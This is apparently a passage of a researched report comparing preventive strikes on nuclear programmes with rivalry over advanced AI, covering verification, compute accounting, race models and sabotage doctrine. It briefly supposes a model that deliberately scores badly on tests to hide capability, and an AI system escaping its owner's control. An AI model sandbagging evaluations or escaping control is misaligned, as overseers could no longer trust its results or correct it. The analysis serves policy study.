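In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. They later counted 16 actual attacks between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they counted only two peacetime attacks, both by Israel.

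| Date | Attacker or possible attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Egypt planned to destroy the Dimona reactor but did not attack it |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq | Iranian aircraft slightly damaged the Osirak reactor during the Iran–Iraq War |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak |
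| 1982–1987 | India | Pakistan | India considered an attack three times and called one off at the last minute |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | The two countries reached an agreement that later collapsed |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Israeli aircraft heavily damaged an unfinished reactor |

Three factors made states more likely to attack or consider attacking: an earlier violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic target, and opposed foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for earlier conflict was nearly three times its standard error (2.845 versus 1.006). Other researchers got the same figures from Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the choice of model was right.

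All three factors affect how dangerous a rival's bomb would seem, so they roughly measure L. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made little difference in the data. This is surprising, because Fuhrmann also reports that the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that India held back from attacking Pakistan partly because of likely condemnation. This may be because the statistical analysis groups attacks together with plans that leaders seriously considered. If the likely consequences stopped a government at the last minute, the data would not show it. L may determine whether a government starts planning an attack, while c matters more to whether it goes through with it.

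Israel's strike on Osirak, a reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, shows how a very large L can make up for doubt about q. International inspectors had access to the reactor, so Iraq would have struggled to use it secretly for weapons. But Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had waited, Iraq would have built several bombs and brought about "another Holocaust". The strike was likely to succeed because the programme depended on one site. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Iraq did not retaliate militarily against Israel at the time.

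People still disagree about whether the raid worked. France refused to help Iraq's programme afterwards, which slowed its progress towards a plutonium bomb. But Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret, and in the 1991 Gulf War American aircraft missed several facilities because the United States did not know about them. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that such strikes can drive a programme underground and give other countries a false sense of security. Israel nevertheless treated the raid as a success. According to IAI, an Italian research institute, the "Begin Doctrine" was also the basis for the attack on Syria in 2007.

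### Iran since 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, some perhaps still secret, and had never fought a direct war with Israel. The second reason no longer applied after the two countries attacked each other directly for the first time in 2024. Israeli air strikes that October also weakened Iran's air defences, which made another attack less risky.

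Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating, as Just Security's *Why War?* points out. Israel lacked the weapons to destroy some of Iran's underground facilities. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* suggests that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu hoped to draw in the United States, which bombed three sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel during the conflict, which lasted 12 days.

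Iran had come close to being able to build a bomb without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that this position failed to deter major attacks, and that from 2023 to 2025 Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. Iranian leaders had concluded that advertising the programme might invite an attack, so they advanced their weapons research quietly while trying to calm tensions. This fits Debs and Monteiro's model well. But the evidence covers only one country over two years, during which Israel also badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah, so Iran would have become less secure even without a nuclear programme.

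INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, judged that the strikes had probably destroyed about 15,000 centrifuges and that the main enrichment plant at Natanz appeared completely inoperable. It found no conclusive public evidence about the underground plant at Fordow. Before the war Iran also had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent (close to weapons grade), and bombing does not reliably destroy such material. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made it harder to find out what was left. Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) warned on the first day of the war that many in Tehran would now push harder for a bomb.

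The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. This much broader campaign is weaker evidence about nuclear prevention than the first war. On the day it began, an American official called Iran's conventional missiles the short-term threat and its nuclear ambitions the ultimate one, according to the Arms Control Association. On 2 March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no nuclear facilities had been hit. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* says that neutralising Iran's whole stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent might require American ground operations at several sites.

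In the formula, s was high for buildings and machines but much lower for the material and knowledge that Iran would need to start again. Each attack also gave Iran more reason to want a bomb and, once inspectors lost access, a better chance of working on one in secret.

### Rivals that already have nuclear weapons

States have very rarely attacked the nuclear facilities of a rival that already had the bomb. Fuhrmann, who wrote before the Iran strikes, found a few proposals and only one attempt, in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. In the 1950s, some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona after the Osirak raid but could not find a partner.

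The most serious case was in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border and the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had few ways to deliver one. Even so, Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying every weapon, and the two governments opened talks that autumn.

In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already at war, and it wanted to stop the bombers from launching conventional missiles at its cities, not to disarm Russia.

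A rival's first usable nuclear weapons therefore raise c sharply without reducing L. A government that fears a rival's bomb has a strong reason to attack before the bomb exists, when its evidence is weakest. The rival has an equally strong reason to hide how close it is to building one.

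## What a rival can see of an advanced AI capability

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The file fits on a few disks, so its owner can hide it easily. The machines that train and run the model are much harder to hide. A rival can therefore learn a good deal about another state's computing power and still know little about its AI.

| What a rival wants to know | What it can partly see | What it can miss |
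|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there a dangerous model? | Large data centres, purchases of chips, published models | A finished model that its developer keeps to itself |
| Quantity: how many copies could run? | Roughly how many chips the owner has | How the owner divides the chips between models and tasks |
| Performance: how capable is it? | Tests of released models | Tests of unreleased models, and better algorithms |
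| Use: what does the owner do with it? | Products on sale | Whether a given computation serves a bank or an army |

### Chips, buildings and algorithms

Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, which makes the chips relatively easy to count. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that most of the supply comes from American companies such as Nvidia, working with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Data centres also need so much electricity that outsiders can find the largest ones. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a ranking of them by power capacity. The largest in operation was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think rivals can probably see AI projects fairly well as long as training the best models takes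 many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

Even an exact count of chips doesn't show who is using them or how efficiently. The owner of a data centre may not be the one using it, and Brundage cites a 2025 report that Chinese companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get round American limits on chips. If a better algorithm lets a developer do the same work with a quarter of the chips, a rival that counts only chips will underestimate the developer's effective computing power by a factor of four.

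In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than comparable American ones. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report that senior American policymakers professed to be surprised. The article also describes the opposite mistake of overestimating a rival's progress, in which Washington sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concludes that China is racing ahead in AI.

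Spies can learn things about an AI capability that satellite images don't show. A RAND study that Brundage cites found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably stopping sophisticated state attackers, so a foreign government might already know more about some unreleased models than the public does. But a spy who steals a model's weights to find out how good it is also gets a copy of the model, so the victim can't easily tell whether the thief wanted to assess the model or use it.

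### Why a release date is a poor marker

A developer can use an AI model internally as soon as training ends, whereas HMS *Dreadnought* could not threaten anyone before it went to sea. If the model speeds up the developer's own research, the developer benefits before any outsider has used it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and outsiders know the figures only because the company published them.

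On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the level of cyber capability it classes as "critical", Reuters reported. On 3 September it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers has the full capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web. A rival government that tried only the public version would learn little about the capabilities the British testers saw.

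Some models may never reach the public. In late September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. On 6 October, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model. A rival that used product launches to date American capabilities would have missed both models.

Voluntary announcements give rivals only part of the information they lack. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what their technology will do, because this attracts investment. A company that fears theft or sabotage has an incentive to understate it. A rival that reads an announcement must therefore guess which incentive was stronger.

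### How well developers can measure their own models

A rival that obtained a developer's private test results would still not know exactly how capable the model was. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks, and that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Those tasks might not distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon.

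A model's test results also depend on the software used to run it. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working information. A rival that tested a stolen copy without the right software could badly underestimate what the model can do.

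It is also much easier for a state to prove that it has an AI capability than that it lacks one, so a single demonstration can alarm its rivals but can't reassure them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it. To prove it lacks one, it would have to supply many kinds of evidence, and a rival could still suspect a hidden team or a model that deliberately scored badly on tests.

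### Vaynman and Volpe's case against arms control for AI

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in their "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors would have to examine a model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it, which would expose too many unrelated secrets. They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krawec (2026) is more hopeful that the agency's methods can guide AI verification, and goes through them one at a time in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*.

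Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and added missile launchers could pass for an ordinary one. They suggest that engineers could convert civilian systems for war in hours instead of the months it used to take.

One proposal is a "cartel" of leading AI states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI without limiting how much of it members had. Members might put a cryptographic watermark in every military model, run these models on special chips and isolated networks, and require them to explain their decisions in ways that civilian models need not. Auditors would check the military systems. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy its members' military AI. Companies might join because staying out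 would cost them business. The American chemical industry, for example, supported taking part in the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets threatened to cost it $600 million a year.

A state that wanted to cheat could leave out the watermark and run the model in a commercial data centre. Auditors would then have to inspect civilian systems too, which the cartel was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel can work only if no member can keep a secret advantage for long or gain very much from it, and if the first to build human-level AI cannot eliminate its rivals. The cartel is therefore least likely to work when leaders expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, because these conditions then fail.

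### Checking a computation without seeing it

Several technical proposals suggest that inspectors could check a model without seeing it. Brundage agrees that signals visible from outside probably can't show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, but he thinks special hardware could confirm that an AI system has certain properties without revealing the rest of it.

Harack and colleagues describe how this might work. Hardware in a data centre would compute a short string, called a cryptographic commitment, from the code and data in use. The string would not reveal the data, but it would later let the owner prove that inspectors were being shown the same data. The owner would then send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that the parties would build and guard together. Machines there would check the data against the commitments, run the agreed tests and report only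 the results. One version of the scheme uses security features already in some leading AI chips, while the other needs new devices in the network that connects the chips.

Other methods reveal more and need less preparation. The table covers the six considered in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), with whistleblowers and interviews sharing a row. It also includes ordinary inspections, which could begin immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

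| Method | What it checks | What it could give away | Could states rely on it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Where the chips are, which armed forces may want to hide | Yes, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Security features inside AI chips | What code and data the chips used | Models and code, if someone breaks the protection | Not against a determined state |
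| Taps on the network between chips | Whether data traffic matches the declared work | The traffic, unless only a sealed machine reads it | No, the equipment and analysis need development |
| Power meters and similar sensors, with reruns of some of the work | Whether the declared work is real and explains all the chips' activity | The code and data in the reruns | No, for the same reason |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Anything else the staff know | Partly, but nobody knows how well it would work |
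| National intelligence | Whether declarations are true and complete | Anything the spies find | Partly, but it is hard for third parties to confirm |

New safeguards are hard to build into chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a Chinese buyer could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden functions, and an American buyer of a Chinese chip would have the same problem. New chips would also take years to replace enough of the old ones. Devices outside the chips can be made with older manufacturing methods that both sides could supervise, and Harack and colleagues think that with a focused effort, people might design, build and install them in as little as several months.

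Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious work. For AI in weapons, they expected only limited verification even after those five years. Their view partly agrees with Vaynman and Volpe's. The main disagreement is over data centres, and it depends on whether engineers can build a system that reports compliance and nothing else. Harack argued again in *AI Verification* (April 2026) that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

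This is a forecast about technology that largely does not exist yet. Brundage also co-wrote both technical reports, so the three works do not independently support one another. Five years may also be too slow. In 2025, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better than people. Even a perfect system would check only whether the rule was followed. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove that a model had scored below some limit on a test without showing that the limit kept anyone safe.

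### Computing power that nobody has accounted for

A state could follow every rule in its declared data centres and break the rules elsewhere. To address this, Brundage proposes compute accounting. A chip can carry out only so many operations a second, so inspectors who know how many chips a state has and what most of them were doing can calculate the most work it could have done in secret. Brundage calls the computing that remains unexplained "dark compute".

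The share of a state's chips that inspectors must account for depends on what a rival fears. Suppose a state has a million advanced chips and a dangerous training run needs 20,000 of them for several months (these numbers are invented). If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips, 50,000 are left, which is more than enough for the run. To rule it out, they must account for more than 98 per cent. If better algorithms then cut the requirement to 5,000 chips, inspectors must account for more than 99.5 per cent.

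Inspectors also need an accurate count of all the state's chips. If it has secretly made or smuggled in another 30,000, inspectors could account for every chip they know about and still miss the training run. This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. A ban on large training runs would encourage cheats to spread the work over many small sites, each hard to detect.

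Tracking new chips would be harder if China built a separate supply chain, because inspectors would have to learn a second set of technologies and the two countries would depend on each other less. Brundage still thinks tracking would be possible as long as advanced chip factories remain so expensive that others can see them. Chips already in use are a separate problem because nobody tracked all of them from the factory.

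### Whether seeing more calms rivals

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote the opening argument in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states know powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She would prefer a faster race with more transparency, using chip tracking, hardware audits and signs of energy use. The missile gap supports part of her argument, because better information showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than Washington had feared. But accurate information calms a state only if it had been overestimating its rival, and DeepSeek's R1 showed Washington that China was more advanced in AI than it had assumed.

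*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when rivals are close. Teams race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

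Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, and each considers defeat as bad as a disaster. A team that knows only its own capability does best to set its safety level at half its capability, if its rival does the same. A team with a capability of 0.8 therefore chooses 0.4, and if it wins, the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Now suppose the teams can see each other's capability, and the rival's is 0.7. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the rival could score 0.7 by dropping all its precautions. The leader can then be sure of staying ahead only by cutting its own safety level to about 0.1, which raises the risk to 90 per cent.

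If the rival's capability had been 0.2, the leader could have raised its safety level to 0.6, cutting the risk to 40 per cent. Over all possible pairs of teams in this example, the two effects cancel out, and the average risk is 67 per cent whether or not the teams can see each other's capabilities. It is 50 per cent if they don't know their own. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous, but in this example the increase comes from teams learning their own capabilities, not their rivals'.

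*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar model to states and also finds that information about rivals can either increase or reduce competition. States that discover a large gap between them compete less, while those that discover they are close may compete harder. The danger also usually grows the more a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In a simplified version with two equal rivals, both settle on a safety level of 0.5 if giving up 0.01 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by one percentage point, and on 0.25 if it raises that chance by two points.

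Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading AI powers to stay roughly level. If they do, these models suggest that revealing exactly how capable each side is could make the race more dangerous. But the online encyclopedia entry *ai race* warns that if teams come to believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder for them to trust one another. The models also leave out the possibility of rivals using what they learn to negotiate.

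Rivals could, however, verify each other's precautions without learning who is ahead. Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre is designed to allow this. In the example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, suppose both teams accept a verified minimum safety level of 0.5. The rival can then score no more than 0.2, so the leader can raise its safety level to almost 0.6 and still win. The risk of disaster falls from 90 to about 40 per cent. The weaker team loses the race either way, so it has a reason to accept the minimum only if it fears a disaster more than defeat.

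## Whether an AI lead would provoke sabotage or war

A rival that sees another state pulling ahead in AI can try to stop the leader instead of speeding up its own work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this possibility already restrains the great powers. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

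### The MAIM argument, premise by premise

| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The first state to build superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone | Nuclear weapons still protect the rivals, and the system stays under control |
| Rivals would recognise the attempt in time | Progress is hidden or comes too fast |
| Rivals could disable the project fairly easily | The project is well defended or spread over many sites |
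| Sabotage would cost the rivals less than letting the project succeed | Sabotage leads to a major war |
| The leader, expecting sabotage, gives up the attempt | The leader hides the project, protects it or hurries |

Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy because a rival has many options, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They therefore think MAIM already describes the situation among the AI powers. To make it safer, they suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a small act of sabotage for the start of a war. They also suggest building large data centres away from cities and helping rivals tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial AI.

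Despite its name, MAIM has more in common with the Israeli raids on reactors than with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy attacks, but a state that relies on MAIM must act before its rival's project succeeds, on whatever evidence it has by then. MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. If one state starts to protect its data centres well, its rival has a reason to act before those protections are finished.

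The first four premises correspond to the condition for a preventive attack, q × s × L > c. Here q is the probability the attacker assigns to the threat being real, s is the chance that the attack works, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the loss the attacker would incur by attacking. MAIM's critics dispute all four values.

### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also expect rivals to attack, but they see this as a reason not to race. They criticise the view that the United States should build superintelligence first through a programme like the Manhattan Project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme in 2024.

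Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions this view needs. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and come suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. But if both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

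Katzke and Futerman argue that a state leading the race to superintelligence could avoid provoking sabotage or war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, in which case the leader cannot count on winning.

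Even a state that won the race would face two more dangers. A system able to defeat a superpower would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and racing leaves less time to prevent that. If the owner kept control, the few people directing the system would have unprecedented power at home. Katzke and Futerman think such power is probably incompatible with democratic checks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Supporters of racing usually see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper illustrates the supporters' view with numbers. Racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. If the dangers of racing lower a racing state's payoff by 1.5, the game becomes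 a trust dilemma, because racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than mutual restraint, while mutual racing is worth 0.5, still more than holding back alone.

Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who share the assumptions behind the race. A government that expects AI to bring gradual economic gains can try to lead without giving its rivals much reason to attack. A ban on superintelligence may also be harder to verify than Katzke and Futerman hope. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, whereas Vaynman and Volpe think neither is true of AI in general. A single giant government project might well be easy to recognise, but if a company could train the same model in its commercial data centres, inspectors would still face the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe.

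An American race to superintelligence may also provoke the Chinese competition it is meant to beat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear bent on racing. If they are right, the United States would be reacting to a Chinese effort that does not yet exist.

### How much a rival could lose

James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains why states attack rising rivals, doubts that AI would shift power enough to justify an attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with well-protected nuclear weapons would be very hard to conquer even if its enemy had superintelligence. That would change only if AI could enable a first strike that destroyed all the state's nuclear weapons, or provide an almost perfect defence against them.

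A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If the victim had 300 weapons in separate places and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be only 5 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, the attacker would miss at least one about a quarter of the time.

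These figures assume that the weapons fail independently, but a cyberattack on the command system might disable many of them at once. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. He adds that an attack on communications would have only a temporary effect unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government.

He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because the other side could use decoys or missiles that change course at random. Even a superintelligence could not predict those changes if it lacked the information that determines them.

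Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side willing to accept more nuclear risk can prevail over a stronger opponent. In his view, faster economic growth from AI would not change this, so he sees little reason for intensive racing or preventive attacks. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread propaganda that destroys trust.

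His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. An AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders would overcome the country's nuclear deterrent, though he considers this fanciful. He accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory and could weaken existing nuclear forces until their owners adapted. Adapting takes time and money, and a state might feel very exposed in the meantime.

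The more serious difficulty is that governments act on the loss they expect, as Karl Mueller notes in the same collection. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis. But if governments came to share Fearon's view, they would have much less reason to race or to sabotage a rival that was racing.

### What a rival would know and what it could destroy

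MAIM requires a rival to know when to act. The AI Frontiers article that reported Washington's surprise at DeepSeek's R1 argues that this is the theory's main weakness, because a rival can learn little about a project's algorithms from its chips and buildings. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Because AI systems improve month by month, a rival could wait too long for clear evidence, or attack early and start a war over an ordinary product.

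The same essay questions whether an attack would succeed, because the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets and neither could hit so many in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The author made these objections in an earlier essay with two RAND colleagues.

This objection is strong against the idea that a rival could end a whole country's AI effort, but weaker against the idea that it could delay a single project. A six-month disruption would erase a laboratory's six-month lead. The rival might then have to disrupt the project repeatedly. If each attempt had a 60 per cent chance of delaying the project by six months, the chance of four successes in a row, enough for a two-year delay, would be 13 per cent. The victim would also learn from each attempt where its defences were weak.

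The fifth premise, that the leader will give up, is open to a separate doubt. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, analysed the case of an American lead. China would have to expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless and be willing to sabotage the project. The United States would then have to back down instead of escalating. If each of these three conditions had a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all three being met would be only 34 per cent.

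Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticisms later that year, arguing that deterrence can work even if a rival's view of a project is imperfect. This is plausible because rivals can deter the leader without being certain of detecting or stopping its project. Suppose that a superintelligence project is worth 100 to the leader if it succeeds, and that attempting it uses resources worth 40. The leader should give up once it thinks sabotage is more than 60 per cent likely to stop the project.

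But a rival that acts on poor information will sometimes sabotage a harmless project, and a state that may be sabotaged anyway has less reason to hold back.

### Why sabotage may be more likely than war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three ways the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, could lead to preventive war. They concluded that such a war is unlikely, but more likely if a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it wants to prevent a monopoly.

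The preventive-attack condition suggests a reason for the difference. Before anyone has AGI, a potential attacker can only guess how powerful it will be. A state that already has it knows much more about what a second owner could do, and may also have better means of attack. Suppose an attack could prevent a loss of 100, but the attacker would lose 30 by attacking. If q is 0.4 and s is 0.3 before AGI exists, the expected benefit of attacking is 12, which is less than the attacker would lose. If they rise to 0.8 and 0.5 for the first owner, the benefit is 40, which is more. The state that deploys first may therefore be a greater danger to its rivals than they are to it. Nuclear weapons on the other side could still increase the attacker's losses enough to prevent an attack.

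China may also have reasons not to sabotage American AI projects. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that it might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans build AGI first, copying the results through espionage and then putting them to better use. Sabotage would destroy what China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

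Some forms of sabotage short of war are harder to deter than war because they take few resources. As Mueller points out, a state can deter attacks by making them likely to fail only if attacking takes a lot of resources. Suppose a rival believes it has a 50 per cent chance of losing something worth 100, and an act of sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of preventing that loss. The attempt is worth making if it takes resources worth less than 2.5. The threat of punishment may not deter the rival either, because the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible.

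Even if sabotage takes few resources, the risk of escalation could still make it a bad choice. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it leads to a war with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss rises by 10 and the attempt is no longer worthwhile. A government that thinks it can keep sabotage secret will estimate a lower chance of war. So Burdette and Demelash could be right that war is unlikely while Hendrycks and colleagues are right to expect sabotage.

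Attacks on data centres happen in wars with other causes. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The bombings show that data centres are vulnerable to attack, but are little evidence of how a state would respond to a rival's lead in AI.

### RAND's models of racing and sabotage

Game theory can show which assumptions lead to cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner receives A and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has an equal chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates,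 both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the greater risk of disaster.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. A country can then expect the following payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 44 − c |
| Country accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival is careful (66 instead of 60) or accelerates too (50 instead of 34). Both countries therefore accelerate and receive 50 each, although they would have received 60 each if both had been careful. If c is 25, mutual care is stable because a country that accelerates against a careful rival receives 51 instead of 60. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that is careful alone receives 19 instead of 35.

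The result changes when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here and is the value of the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating. If c is higher, a country should be careful when it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is more than 16/c. The confidence it needs falls as the shared danger grows, from 64 per cent when c is 25 to 16 per cent when c is 100.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger the same way. If one thinks c is 25 and the other thinks it is 10, the second will accelerate regardless, and the first, knowing this, will do the same. A country can also be worse off if it wrongly thinks its rival is reckless.

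Another assumption makes racing look better in the model. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the harm from a disaster even if the careful one wins, so caution doesn't reduce the danger. If they suffered it only when the accelerating country won, then with the same numbers, a harm above about 53 would make it better to be careful even against a rival that races.

In a repeated version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose c is 10, and that these returns are 3 each if both are careful, 2 each if both accelerate, and 4 for a country that accelerates alone. If each country responds to the other's acceleration by accelerating in every later round, restraint holds if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below about 62 per cent. Above that level, a country gains more from the chance to win now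 than it loses from the later punishment. Two countries can therefore stay careful while they think AGI is distant, even if they would accelerate if they expected it in the next round.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. In its starting model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes growing shared risks, such as misuse of AI or loss of control.

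An invented example shows one way that sabotage can become the best choice. Suppose two states' economies each grow by 5 if neither sabotages the other, and an act of sabotage lowers the saboteur's growth by 1 and the victim's by 3. A state that cares only about its own growth would never sabotage its rival. But if each state counts half of its rival's growth as a loss to itself, it gains 1.5 from lowering the rival's growth by 3, which is more than the 1 it loses. Both states therefore choose sabotage, and both economies grow by 1 instead of 5.

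In both RAND models, shared danger makes cooperation possible, but repetition helps cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model and harms it in Root's. Neither model can be used to estimate how large the danger is. The results also depend on governments believing in the danger, because a leader who thinks the risks of AI are exaggerated is in effect playing a version of the game in which the danger is small.

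### Whether the leader can reassure its rivals

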